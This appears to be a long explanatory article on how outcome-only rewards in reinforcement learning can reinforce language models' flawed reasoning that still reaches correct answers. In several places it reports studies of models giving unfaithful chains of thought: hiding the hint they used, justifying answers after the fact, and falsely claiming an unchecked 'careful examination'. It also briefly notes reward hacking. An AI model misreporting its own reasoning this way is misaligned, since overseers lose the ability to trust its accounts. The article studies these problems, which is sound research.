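# Compensating errors when only the final answer of multistep reasoning is graded

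## What does it mean to grade only the final answer?

Compensating errors are mistakes whose effects cancel, so the final result is still correct. Bookkeepers have long known about them. A trial balance compares a firm's total debits with its total credits, and a gap between the two means that someone has made a mistake. But if one mistake adds 9 pounds to the debits and an unrelated one adds 9 pounds to the credits, the totals agree and the check misses both mistakes. Climate modellers have also seen models match an observed total because their errors offset each other. The same problem now arises with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train many of them to solve multistep problems by rewarding a correct final answer, whatever steps led to it.

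### Training on answers that a program can check

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. Given a word problem, a model may output the answer at once, or it may first write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how much these steps can help. It used prompts containing a few worked examples. In one, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3. The example works out that the cans hold 6 balls, adds 5 and 6, and then gives the answer, 11. With eight such examples, Google's model PaLM beat all earlier results on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

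Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model attempts a problem, a rule or a second model gives the attempt a score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A complete attempt, including the reasoning and the answer, is called a rollout. Because sampling involves chance, the same model can produce many different rollouts on the same problem. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of rollouts for each problem and compares each rollout's reward with the group's average.

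What the model learns then depends heavily on what the reward measures. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. In the version that Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, describe as common practice, a program extracts the answer from a rollout $o$ and compares it with the reference answer $a^*$:

$$R(o, a^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the two answers match} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

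Some systems give a failed rollout 0 instead of −1, as *F-GRPO* (2026) notes, but the reasoning does not affect the reward in either case. A process reward, by contrast, depends on the quality of the reasoning steps. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) writes it as a sum of scores, one for each step given the steps before it. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) made the same distinction, using the terms "outcome supervision" and "process supervision", and warned that outcome supervision may reward a process that people would not endorse.

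Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. In the older method, people compared pairs of responses, and developers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function. For a mathematics problem, the function usually compares the model's answer with a known answer, and for code it runs test cases.

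Cost is the most obvious reason why grading only the final answer became the usual way to train reasoning models. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked human annotators to read model solutions to GSM8K problems and mark the first major mistake in each. They discarded about a fifth of the data, because some annotators agreed too little with the others or the problem was ambiguous, and ended with labels for 1,560 solutions. Checking the final answers needed no annotators, because every answer in GSM8K is a whole number that a program can compare with the correct one. Training on final answers was also nearly as accurate. Without reward models, it gave a final-answer error rate of 23.5 per cent, against 22.3 per cent for training on human-written solutions.

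An automatic check can also grade far more answers than any team of human readers could. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such training run by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each training step used 16 rollouts on each of 32 problems, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. One part of the reward was for a correct answer and the other was for putting the reasoning between the prescribed markers, so neither depended on the content of the reasoning. Over the run, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

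DeepSeek had reasons besides cost for not grading the steps. Its researchers suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. They also distrusted learned reward models, whether for answers or for steps, because they had seen models in large-scale training resort to reward hacking, or finding outputs that score well without being good. A fixed rule gives a model less to exploit and leaves little room for dispute, since 65 either equals the reference answer or does not. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, adds that such rules remove the subjectivity of human preference labels. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) credits DeepSeek's result with showing that outcome rewards could train reasoning while greatly reducing the need for costly step-by-step supervision. *What Outcome RL Buys* (October 2026) still described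 the approach as a standard way to train reasoning models.

Bista calls answer checking "simple but brittle", since a correct answer in an unexpected format can fail the comparison, leaving a sound solution unrewarded. Rewarding an unsound solution is a more awkward problem. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), RLVR can fail only if a model finds solutions that pass the check without being genuinely correct. The guide's example is code that exploits weak tests, but a correct number reached through unsound reasoning also fits this description. As Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, formal proofs avoid this problem because a proof checker verifies the whole argument. However, most training problems in mathematics come with an answer and no formal proof.

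### A right answer from two mistakes

Suppose a shop cuts a price of 80 by 25 per cent and then adds 5 for delivery. A sound solution takes 25 per cent of 80, which is 20, subtracts it to get 60, and adds 5 to find that the customer pays 65.

A faulty solution calculates 25 per cent of 80 as 15, subtracts 15 from 80 to get 65, and gives 65 as the answer, leaving out delivery.

Either mistake alone would have spoiled the result:

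| | Delivery added | Delivery left out |
|---|---|---|
| Discount taken as 20 | 65 | 60 |
| Discount taken as 15 | 70 | 65 |

The wrong discount raises the answer by 5 and the missing delivery charge lowers it by 5. An answer checker receives 65 from both solutions, compares it with the reference answer of 65, and returns a reward of 1 both times. Comparing the answers more carefully would not help, because they are the same. A rollout that gets the discount right and leaves out only the delivery charge is closer to a sound solution, but it receives a reward of −1.

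The cancellation can be stated exactly. Let $E$ be the set of errors in a solution, two or more of them, and let $f(S)$ be the answer that follows if the errors in $S$ stay and someone corrects all the others. The errors are compensating errors when

$$f(E) = a^* \quad \text{and} \quad f(\{e\}) \neq a^* \ \text{ for every } e \in E.$$

In the delivery problem, the discount error alone gives 70, the delivery error alone gives 60, and the two together give the correct answer, 65. The definition deliberately excludes false statements that don't affect the answer. For example, a solution that does all the arithmetic correctly but calls the 5 a sales tax also reaches 65, but it has no compensating errors because the wrong label doesn't change the result.

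Applying the test, however, requires knowing what the solution would have been with one error corrected. That is easy to work out for a short sum, but there may be no definite answer for a long solution whose whole method is mistaken, so it is unsurprising that researchers have mostly counted a wider class of cases.

Ding and colleagues call that class flawed positives. A "positive" is a solution that the answer checker passes, and it is flawed if its final answer is correct but at least one of its steps is logically invalid. Flawed positives include every solution with compensating errors, as well as solutions that reach the correct answer through a lucky guess, an unproved assumption or a remembered answer. A step is valid if its conclusion follows from what came before, so a step can be invalid even when its conclusion is true. In the faulty delivery solution, the first step is false.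 The second, 80 minus 15, is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. The last gives the true amount, 65, but does not follow from the earlier steps because the delivery charge is missing.

Other papers use different terms. Wang and colleagues write of "false positives", as do Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. The term can mislead, because a false positive is ordinarily a case that a test wrongly passes, and here the test was right about the answer. Uesato and colleagues measure "trace error", the share of problems with correct final answers for which the model's solution has at least one incorrect step. A trace error of 10 per cent therefore means one in ten of the problems answered correctly, not one in ten of all problems.

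These studies also define flaws differently. Uesato and colleagues had annotators look for major mistakes, meaning steps that give incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Wang and colleagues let annotators disregard minor errors that do not affect the answer, whereas Mang and colleagues make such errors one of their six categories. The solution with the imaginary sales tax would thus count as flawed for Mang and colleagues but could well pass with Wang and colleagues. The faulty delivery solution should count as flawed under any of these definitions, and Wang and colleagues include calculation mistakes "potentially offset by other errors" in their list. The rates of flawed positives in different papers therefore do not measure quite the same thing, and none is quite a rate of compensating errors.

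### False steps, and steps that did not produce the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. This is a separate question from whether the written steps are true.

Suppose the prompt for the delivery problem mentions that a colleague thinks the answer is 65. A model might take its answer from that remark and then write out the sound solution. Every step would be true, but none of them would have produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models frequently answered from a hint in the prompt and left the hint out of their chains of thought. A chain of thought can also be false but faithful, if the model really does compute 25 per cent of 80 as 15 and use the 15 in later steps.

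Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label more than a thousand chains of thought from four models. The experts judged 185 of the 790 chains with correct answers unfaithful (23 per cent) and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers faithful (nearly half). One common form of unfaithfulness was post-hoc reasoning, where the steps justify an answer that the model had already settled on. These figures deserve some caution because nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so the experts relied on signs in the text. The sign they found most often was a skipped step, and Wang and colleagues would count skipping an essential step as a flaw in the solution itself. Unfaithful reasoning and flawed reasoning are distinct, but the people who label solutions cannot always tell them apart.

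Mang and colleagues found more direct evidence that a model can have an answer without writing out the working. They made a model output only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely candidates. These included the correct answer for 33 to 73 per cent of problems, depending on the problem set. Allowing 64 candidates makes this a generous test, and the result does not show that the model ignores its reasoning when it has written some. An early experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that the written steps do matter. When their models wrote the chain of thought after the answer instead of before it, the gain in accuracy almost disappeared, so writing the steps first must have contributed to that gain. Even so, Wei and colleagues said only that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have reached its answer.

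The text of the faulty delivery solution does not show how the model reached its answer. The model may have made two separate errors that happened to cancel. Or it may already have had 65, perhaps from a similar problem in its training data, and written a discount of 15 to make the subtraction give that answer. Both cases count as compensating errors, since the definition concerns what the written steps imply. Correcting the discount would have changed the model's answer only in the first case.

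## How can wrong steps lead to a right answer?

Wrong steps can end in a right answer in four ways, only the first of which involves compensating errors. Two or more errors may cancel, as in the faulty delivery solution. An error may affect only something that the question doesn't ask about. A step may rest on an unproven assumption that happens to be true. Or the model may have memorized the answer, so that the written steps play no part in producing it.

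### Six types of flaw

Mang and colleagues trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with an outcome reward, then sorted the flaws in its solutions by type. They examined four solutions to each of 170 problems, most of them from competitions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of flaw types, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then classified each flawed solution by hand.

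| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not 0; in fact $x = 2$ | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Finds that $n^2+n$ is even for $n$ = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After some confused steps, writes the correct $x = 1003$ with no derivation | 21 |
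| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the largest possible triangle is | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds $x = -5$ where $x = 5$ is correct, but the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

Of the 131 cases, 73 are neglected preconditions, overgeneralizations or unverified assumptions. In the examples of these types, the model uses a true claim without justifying it. Proving the claim would not change the answer, so these are not compensating errors.

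A model can also reach a right answer by guessing where a proof is needed, though such guesses are often wrong. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, describe a solution by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a problem from the Putnam, an American university competition. The problem asks for which positive integers $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. Claude gave a solution for $n = 1$ (with the values of $b$ and $c$ swapped by mistake), tried one set of numbers for $n = 2$, which failed, and claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every larger $n$. Its answer, $n = 1$, is correct. The researchers then had Claude retry, twice each, the problems on which it had taken such shortcuts. Of the 26 new attempts, 17 contained a shortcut, and only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer.

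This scheme has no separate type for errors that cancel each other out. Mang and colleagues instructed Gemini to classify them under outcome irrelevance, with examples such as two miscalculated numbers that add up to the correct value. The count of 15 therefore includes both compensating errors and single errors that don't affect the final answer, such as the wrong sign of $x$.

A few more compensating errors may be among the numerical coincidences. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is a single error, and the trick is unreliable, since it turns 36/63 into 1 when the true value is 4/7. Another example in the instructions is less clear. A problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability. The correct probability is 7/22, a faulty solution gets 9/20, and both sums are 29. These are compensating errors if separate mistakes produced the 9 and the 20, since the first alone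 would have given 31 and the second alone 27, but not if one mistaken method produced the whole fraction.

Miracle steps can look like cancellation too. In one example, a wrong equation leads to $x = -827$, and the next line gives the correct $x = 73$. The jump to 73 is unjustified, but 73 would still be right if the equation were corrected, so these are not compensating errors. If compensating errors occur only under outcome irrelevance and numerical coincidence, they make up at most 37 of the 131, and the examples suggest far fewer.

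### How often would random errors cancel?

A simple calculation shows why true cancellation should be uncommon on most problems. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and each passes on a yes or a no. Each step has a 0.1 probability of flipping the result, independently of the other steps. The final answer is right if the number of flips is even, which has probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.8^{10}\right) \approx 0.554.$$

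The probability of no flips is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$. The probability of a right answer is 0.554, so the probability of reaching the right answer with two or more errors is 0.554 − 0.349 = 0.205. This means 37 per cent of right answers (0.205 divided by 0.554) contain errors. All of these are compensating errors, since a single flip would have changed the answer.

Now suppose each step passes on one of $m$ possible values. An error replaces the correct result of a step with one of the other $m-1$ values, all equally likely, and a sound step never turns a wrong value into a right one. If each of $n$ steps has error probability $\varepsilon$, the final answer is right with probability

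$$\frac{1}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon m}{m-1}\right)^{n}.$$

For ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this gives:

| Possible values | Answers that are right | Right answers that contain errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 37% |
| 4 | 43% | 19% |
| 10 | 38% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 0.08% |

The AIME allows 1,000 answers, the whole numbers from 0 to 999. With that many equally likely values, only about one right answer in 1,300 would come from a solution containing errors. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 20 raises the share to about one in 200, mostly because error-free solutions become rarer.

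Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, proved a more general limit. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and a step that starts from a wrong value lands on the right one with probability at most $c$. As the number of steps grows, the probability of a right answer approaches a value no higher than $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. For a yes/no result, $c$ equals $\varepsilon$ and the limit is one half. For 1,000 equally likely values, it is one in 1,000.

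So random cancellation cannot explain many flawed positives on open-ended problems. Mang and colleagues counted 131 flaws in a sample of 680 solutions, far more than one in a thousand. Most flawed positives must therefore come from harmless errors, lucky assumptions, answers known in advance, or errors that are not random.

The calculation probably understates how often errors cancel, because real mistakes are not spread evenly over 1,000 values. People and models drop minus signs, miscount by one and forget factors of two, and a second mistake of the same kind can easily undo the first. Some problems also have far fewer possible results than the form of their answers suggests. In one problem from Mang and colleagues, each round reflects a point in the $x$-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the $y$-axis. The problem gives the point after six rounds, $(-7, -1)$, and asks where it started.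 The model counted each of the three moves as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. Its answer, $(-7, -1)$, was still right, because every two rounds bring a point back to where it was. Miscounting the rounds can therefore lead to only two points, one of which is correct.

### Errors that always cancel

Errors can also cancel because of how a method is built, however many answers are possible. In *The Analyst* (1734), the philosopher George Berkeley argued that the calculus of his time worked this way. He disputed only the reasoning behind its results.

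One of his examples is finding the tangent to the parabola $y^2 = px$ at a given point. Here $x$ is the distance along the axis and $y$ is the height of the curve. The quantity to find is the subtangent, the distance along the axis from directly below the point to where the tangent meets the axis. Let $x$ increase by $dx$, and let the curve rise by $dy$. The tangent lies above the curve, so over the same distance it rises slightly more, by $dy + z$. Similar triangles then give the true value:

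$$\text{subtangent} = \frac{y\,dx}{dy + z}.$$

The mathematicians whom Berkeley criticized treated a tiny piece of the curve as if it were part of the tangent. They left out $z$ and used $y\,dx/dy$. This first error made the divisor too small.

They also needed a value for $dy$. The new point is on the curve, so $(y+dy)^2 = p(x+dx)$. Subtracting $y^2 = px$ and rearranging gives

$$dy = \frac{p\,dx}{2y} - \frac{dy^2}{2y}.$$

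The standard rule dropped the last term as negligibly small and took $dy$ to be $p\,dx/2y$. This second error made the divisor too large, by $dy^2/2y$. Using an ancient theorem by Apollonius about tangents to parabolas, Berkeley showed that $z$ is also exactly $dy^2/2y$. The two errors are equal and opposite, and the method gives

$$\frac{y\,dx}{p\,dx/2y} = \frac{2y^2}{p} = 2x,$$

which is correct.

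The errors cancel even when the increments are large. On the parabola $y^2 = 8x$, the true subtangent at the point where $x = 2$ and $y = 4$ is 4. If $dx$ is 2.5, the curve rises by 2 and the tangent by 2.5. The first error alone gives $4 \times 2.5 / 2 = 5$. With the second error alone, the divisor is 2.5 plus the 0.5 gap between the curve and the tangent, and the result is about 3.3. With both errors, the divisor is 2.5 and the result is 4. Berkeley remarked that the reasoning holds for an increment of a foot or a yard as well as for the smallest one. In his view, people who use such a method without knowing why it works arrive "though not at Science, yet at Truth".

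The web page *George Berkeley*, on the site of Bar-Ilan University's mathematics department, calls Berkeley's account circular, because finding the tangent as Apollonius did is equivalent to the calculation that Berkeley set out to explain. *One of Berkeley's arguments on compensating errors in the calculus* (2011) analyses the mathematics of his argument in detail. Modern calculus justifies dropping the small term by taking a limit as $dx$ shrinks to zero, so no errors have to cancel. But the algebra of Berkeley's example is sound, and it shows that a procedure with two real errors can give the right answer every time. If a language model learned a procedure like this, an answer checker would pass it on every problem where the errors cancelled. Correcting only one of the errors would make the answers worse, as the 5 and the 3.3 show.

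### Steps that repair an earlier mistake

To find out where models go wrong, Dziri and colleagues treated a calculation as a graph. Each node is an intermediate value, and arrows link it to the values that went into it. They then compared a model's graph with the correct one and distinguished three kinds of error:

- A local error is a wrong computation on correct inputs. In the faulty delivery solution, taking 25 per cent of 80 as 15 is a local error.
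- A propagation error is a correct computation on a wrong input, such as subtracting that 15 from 80.
- A restoration error is a correct value from a wrong computation, such as the final 65, which leaves out delivery.

A restoration error may be one of a pair of compensating errors, as it is here, or a jump to an answer the model already had, like the 73 in the miracle-step example.

The tests used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date. Restoration errors were common in logic puzzles and in a task of choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum. In multiplication, they were close to zero as a share of all steps, but solutions with the right answer still often contained errors of some kind. When the models multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size not included in their training, 82.3 per cent of the correct answers had at least one error in the working.

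Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign of memorization. Multiplication problems and their answers may be common in the text that models learn from, while the intermediate steps are rare. They also found that models learned shortcuts for parts of the answer. The last digit of a product, for example, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right even if its working is wrong. However, the 82.3 per cent could be high even if models seldom reach right answers through wrong steps. A version of GPT-3 that the researchers trained on written working did almost perfectly on problem sizes like those in its training and failed on larger ones. When a model rarely produces a sound solution, a few answers that are right despite wrong steps can make up most of its correct answers.

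Arcuschin and colleagues searched for restoration errors in stronger models and found few. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 about 23,000 problems from GSM8K, from a harder set of school competition problems, and from multiple-choice tests in mathematics and physics. Another model checked the solutions in several passes for mistakes that were corrected in a later step without acknowledgement. It flagged between 0 and 0.12 per cent of correct solutions on GSM8K, and between 0.2 and 2.1 per cent on the other two sets.

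Some of the flagged solutions barely qualify as restoration errors. In one, GPT-4o wrote that the number of bananas in a basket was $y = 2 \times y$, which is true only if $y$ is 0. Two steps later it used the correct $y = 2 \times 70$. The false equation looks like a slip of notation, and no later step relied on it. All the problems were older than the models, so the models had probably seen them before. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence of restoration errors outside such cases, but thought a better search might still find some.

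One of their published examples seems to contain compensating errors in the strict sense. In a GSM8K problem, a gardener named Marge has 8 plants left after animals and weeds destroy the others. She pulls some weeds but keeps one because she likes its flowers, which makes 9 plants. Gemini 1.5 Pro assumed that pulling weeds would revive strangled plants. It added one revived plant to the 8 and did not count the weed that Marge kept, so it also got 9. The first mistake alone would have given 10, and the second alone would have given 8. Each mistake changes a small count by one, and errors of this kind are the most likely to cancel. Even here, Gemini may have remembered the answer, because the problem was public.

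The two studies are compatible. Dziri and colleagues counted every wrong intermediate value, in models working beyond what they had learned. Arcuschin and colleagues looked only for mistakes that the model silently corrected in a later step, in models that could solve many of the problems soundly. Their low figures are weak evidence of how common lucky assumptions are, because those don't need correcting.

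### Answers that the model already had

If miracle steps are jumps to an answer the model already has, the model should also be able to give that answer without any working. In the answer-only probe by Mang and colleagues, the model's 64 candidates included the correct answer for 83 per cent of the problems where the written solution had a miracle step, compared with 63 per cent where it had another type of flaw. This difference is what one would expect if a stuck model sometimes jumps to an answer it already has.

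The model could have had an answer available without remembering it, so the researchers considered other explanations. The problems did not seem easy enough to solve without written steps, since even with them the model got fewer than 20 per cent of single attempts at the competition problems right. Blind guessing would not be enough either. On the AIME, 64 different random guesses would include the right answer about 6 per cent of the time, while the lowest rate for any of the four problem sets was 33 per cent. The rates were also similar on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems whose answers include formulas and functions as well as numbers. Mang and colleagues concluded that the model had probably memorized some answers from its training data without being able to reconstruct the solutions.

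That is plausible, but the probe does not establish it. The gap between 83 and 63 per cent is a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, and the problems with miracle steps may have had answers that were easier to estimate. For an AIME problem whose answer is 809, the candidates also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like an estimate than a clear memory. And 63 per cent is also high, so many solutions with other flaws may owe something to an answer the model could recall or estimate from the start.

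Problems that appeared after a model's training data ended are a better test, because the model is unlikely to have seen their answers. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for illogical shortcuts in solutions to the December 2024 Putnam exam by a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet whose training data ended the month before. They reviewed 17 suspected shortcuts in solutions with correct answers and confirmed 14. A model can therefore reach a right answer by an unsound argument without having memorized the answer, although memorization may still explain many of the miracle steps on older problems.

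## Why does rewarding the final answer strengthen some faulty reasoning?

Training with an outcome reward makes flawed positives, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, more likely. But most faulty solutions end in wrong answers, and training makes those less likely. A type of faulty reasoning can therefore become more or less common, depending largely on how often it leads to the right answer and how common it already is.

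### The same credit for every token

GRPO's comparison of each rollout with its group produces a number called the advantage. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, defines the advantage of rollout $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

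Training makes the tokens in a rollout more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With an outcome reward, all the tokens in a rollout have the same advantage. It makes no difference whether a failed rollout earns 0 or −1, because the formula measures each reward relative to the group's mean and spread.

Suppose a model attempts the delivery problem eight times:

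| Rollouts | Discount | Delivery | Answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | Added | 65 | +1 |
| 1 | 15 | Left out | 65 | +1 |
| 1 | 20 | Left out | 60 | −1 |
| 2 | 15 | Added | 70 | −1 |
| 1 | None | Added | 85 | −1 |

The faulty delivery solution gets the same credit as a sound one, even for the tokens that wrongly state 25 per cent of 80 as 15. In the rollout that answers 60, the tokens that calculate the discount correctly get −1.

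Across the whole group, the discount of 20 appears in four rollouts, with a total credit of +2, and the false discount of 15 appears in three, with a total of −1. Training on this group would therefore make the false discount less likely. But a language model generates each token based on the text so far, so the effect of training on how it handles delivery can depend on the discount it has just written. After a discount of 15, leaving out delivery gets +1 and adding it gets −2. Training on this group therefore also makes the model more likely to follow the false discount with the compensating error of leaving out delivery.

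The original version of GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so each token in a short rollout counts for slightly more. This favours the faulty delivery solution a little, since it is one step shorter than a sound one. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a process reward, in which a second model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. A low score for the false discount would lower the advantage of the tokens that state it.

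### Why sound reasoning gains on average

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, even though the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. They call a chain of thought correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Suppose a share $s$ of the rollouts on a problem have correct chains of thought. These reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and the others do so with probability $\beta$. The proof mainly assumes that $\alpha > \beta$. It also needs the group of rollouts to include both right and wrong answers and to be large enough that its average reward is close to the expected value.

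With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is

$$\mu = s\alpha + (1-s)\beta.$$

The average advantage of each kind of reasoning is its own success rate minus $\mu$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$. Substituting for $\mu$ gives

$$\text{sound: } \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

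Since $\alpha > \beta$, the average is positive for sound reasoning and negative for unsound reasoning, which completes the proof.

As an example, let 30 per cent of rollouts be sound, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Out of 100 rollouts, the expected numbers are:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 27 | 3 |
| Unsound reasoning | 14 | 56 |

A sound rollout can still fail, for instance by miscopying its result into the final answer. The mean reward is 0.41, and $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.41 \times 0.59}$, or about 0.49. The average advantage is about +1.00 for sound reasoning and −0.43 for unsound reasoning.

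The second average combines two very different values. Each of the 56 unsound rollouts with a wrong answer gets −0.83, while each of the 14 flawed positives gets +1.20, the same as a sound solution with a right answer. The average is negative only because the failures outnumber the flawed positives four to one. Sound reasoning gains on average, but 34 per cent of the rollouts that training strengthens are flawed positives.

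### Faulty habits that beat the average

The theorem groups all unsound reasoning together, but a model can have many faulty habits, some of which reach the right answer far more often than others. The same calculation applies to each habit separately. If rollouts with a certain habit reach the right answer with probability $b$, their average advantage is $(b-\mu)/\sigma$. Training therefore strengthens any habit whose success rate is above the mean reward $\mu$.

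In the example, suppose 10 of the 70 unsound rollouts share a shortcut that reaches the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, and the other 60 reach it only 10 per cent of the time. That makes 8 + 6 = 14 flawed positives, so $\beta$ is still 0.2 and the theorem still holds. But the shortcut's average advantage is +0.79, not far below that of sound reasoning.

On a hard problem, a habit can be strengthened even if it succeeds much less often than this. If the model solves a problem only 5 per cent of the time, a way of guessing that works 10 per cent of the time is above the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more credit. In a group of 16 rollouts, a correct rollout gets +3.87 if it is the only one, compared with +1 if half the group is correct. A miracle step gets this larger credit too if it produces the only right answer.

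This advantage may not last. The mean reward rises as the model improves, and once it passes 0.8, training starts to discourage a shortcut that works 80 per cent of the time. A faulty habit has to work about as often as the model's best alternative to persist through a long training run. Wen and colleagues found that a substantial share of rollouts on easy problems in their training run still had flawed reasoning after nearly all the answers were right.

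Compensating errors that always cancel would pass this test. A model that used the method Berkeley criticized would get the subtangent right every time, so $\beta$ would be 1 for that problem. Under the strict definition of sound reasoning, $\alpha$ could be no higher, so training would favour neither sound nor faulty reasoning. Sound reasoning does worse if we compare methods, because a model that tries to follow the sound method will sometimes slip. If it slips 10 per cent of the time and the faulty method never fails, training favours the faulty method. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not always hold. They write that biases from a model's earlier training may happen to give right answers, and that RLVR could then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

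### Why the commoner kind of solution gains

If sound solutions and flawed positives are equally successful, the reward favors neither. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that any model that always gives a rewarded answer is optimal under RLVR, however it divides its probability among the rewarded solutions. But training still isn't neutral between them, because a solution gets credit only when the model samples it.

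The effect is easiest to see in a simple model with three possible outputs for one problem: a sound solution (S), a flawed positive (F) and a wrong answer (N). Each has an adjustable score $\theta$, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_S = \frac{e^{\theta_S}}{e^{\theta_S} + e^{\theta_F} + e^{\theta_N}},$$

and likewise for the others. The mean reward is $p = \pi_S + \pi_F$. Training moves each score in proportion to its effect on the mean reward, which calculus gives as

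$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta_S} = \pi_S(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta_F} = \pi_F(1-p).$$

The ratio $\pi_S/\pi_F$ is $e^{\theta_S - \theta_F}$, so its logarithm is $\theta_S - \theta_F$, which changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_S}{\pi_F} = (1-p)(\pi_S - \pi_F).$$

The more common kind becomes more likely relative to the other, although both earn the same reward. Lochab and colleagues derive the equivalent result for GRPO, in which the expected change per update is also proportional to the difference between the two probabilities.

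Solving these equations shows how much the starting point matters. The table gives the percentage of all rollouts that are sound solutions or flawed positives as the mean reward rises from 41 to 99 per cent:

| Right answers | Sound / flawed, if sound starts ahead | Sound / flawed, if flawed starts ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 27 / 14 | 14 / 27 |
| 90% | 72 / 18 | 18 / 72 |
| 99% | 90 / 9 | 9 / 90 |

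Sound and faulty reasoning earn the same reward when they reach the same correct answer. Even if a model were equally likely to produce either, that balance would not last in practice. In a toy experiment, Lochab and colleagues started a model with equal probabilities for its correct outputs, and chance in sampling determined which one came to dominate. A rare solution may also disappear from the samples. If a sound solution has a probability of 1 per cent, only about 15 per cent of groups of 16 rollouts will contain it, and the other groups will give it no credit.

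This also exposes a gap in the argument by Wen and colleagues, who conclude from the average advantages that the probability of sound reasoning rises steadily. Suppose that, in their 100 rollouts, the 14 flawed positives are identical, while each of the other 86 is one of a vast number of equally unlikely texts. If every text had its own score, training would raise the score of the repeated text and barely change any other. Since probabilities add up to 1, sound reasoning as a whole would become less likely, even with $\alpha$ at 0.9 and $\beta$ at 0.2. Real language models don't keep a separate score for each text, and learning from one sound solution usually makes similar ones more likely. The conclusion is therefore plausible, but the averages alone don't prove it.

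There is good evidence that real models narrow to fewer solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) used problems with several correct solutions and a checker that could tell them apart. After RLVR, Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-3B gave less varied correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, it solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way, and after one kind of training it did so for as few as 22. Because all of these solutions were correct, the experiment does not show how often a model would narrow to a flawed solution.

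When solutions earn the same reward, a small change elsewhere in the reward can also determine which one the model favours. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that, with such ties, a tiny change in the reward can make a model's best behaviour jump abruptly. Developers can use this to their advantage, for example by adding a small bonus for good formatting. But a small length penalty, which some developers add to discourage rambling, would favour the faulty delivery solution over the sound one because the faulty one is shorter.

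### Spurious programs
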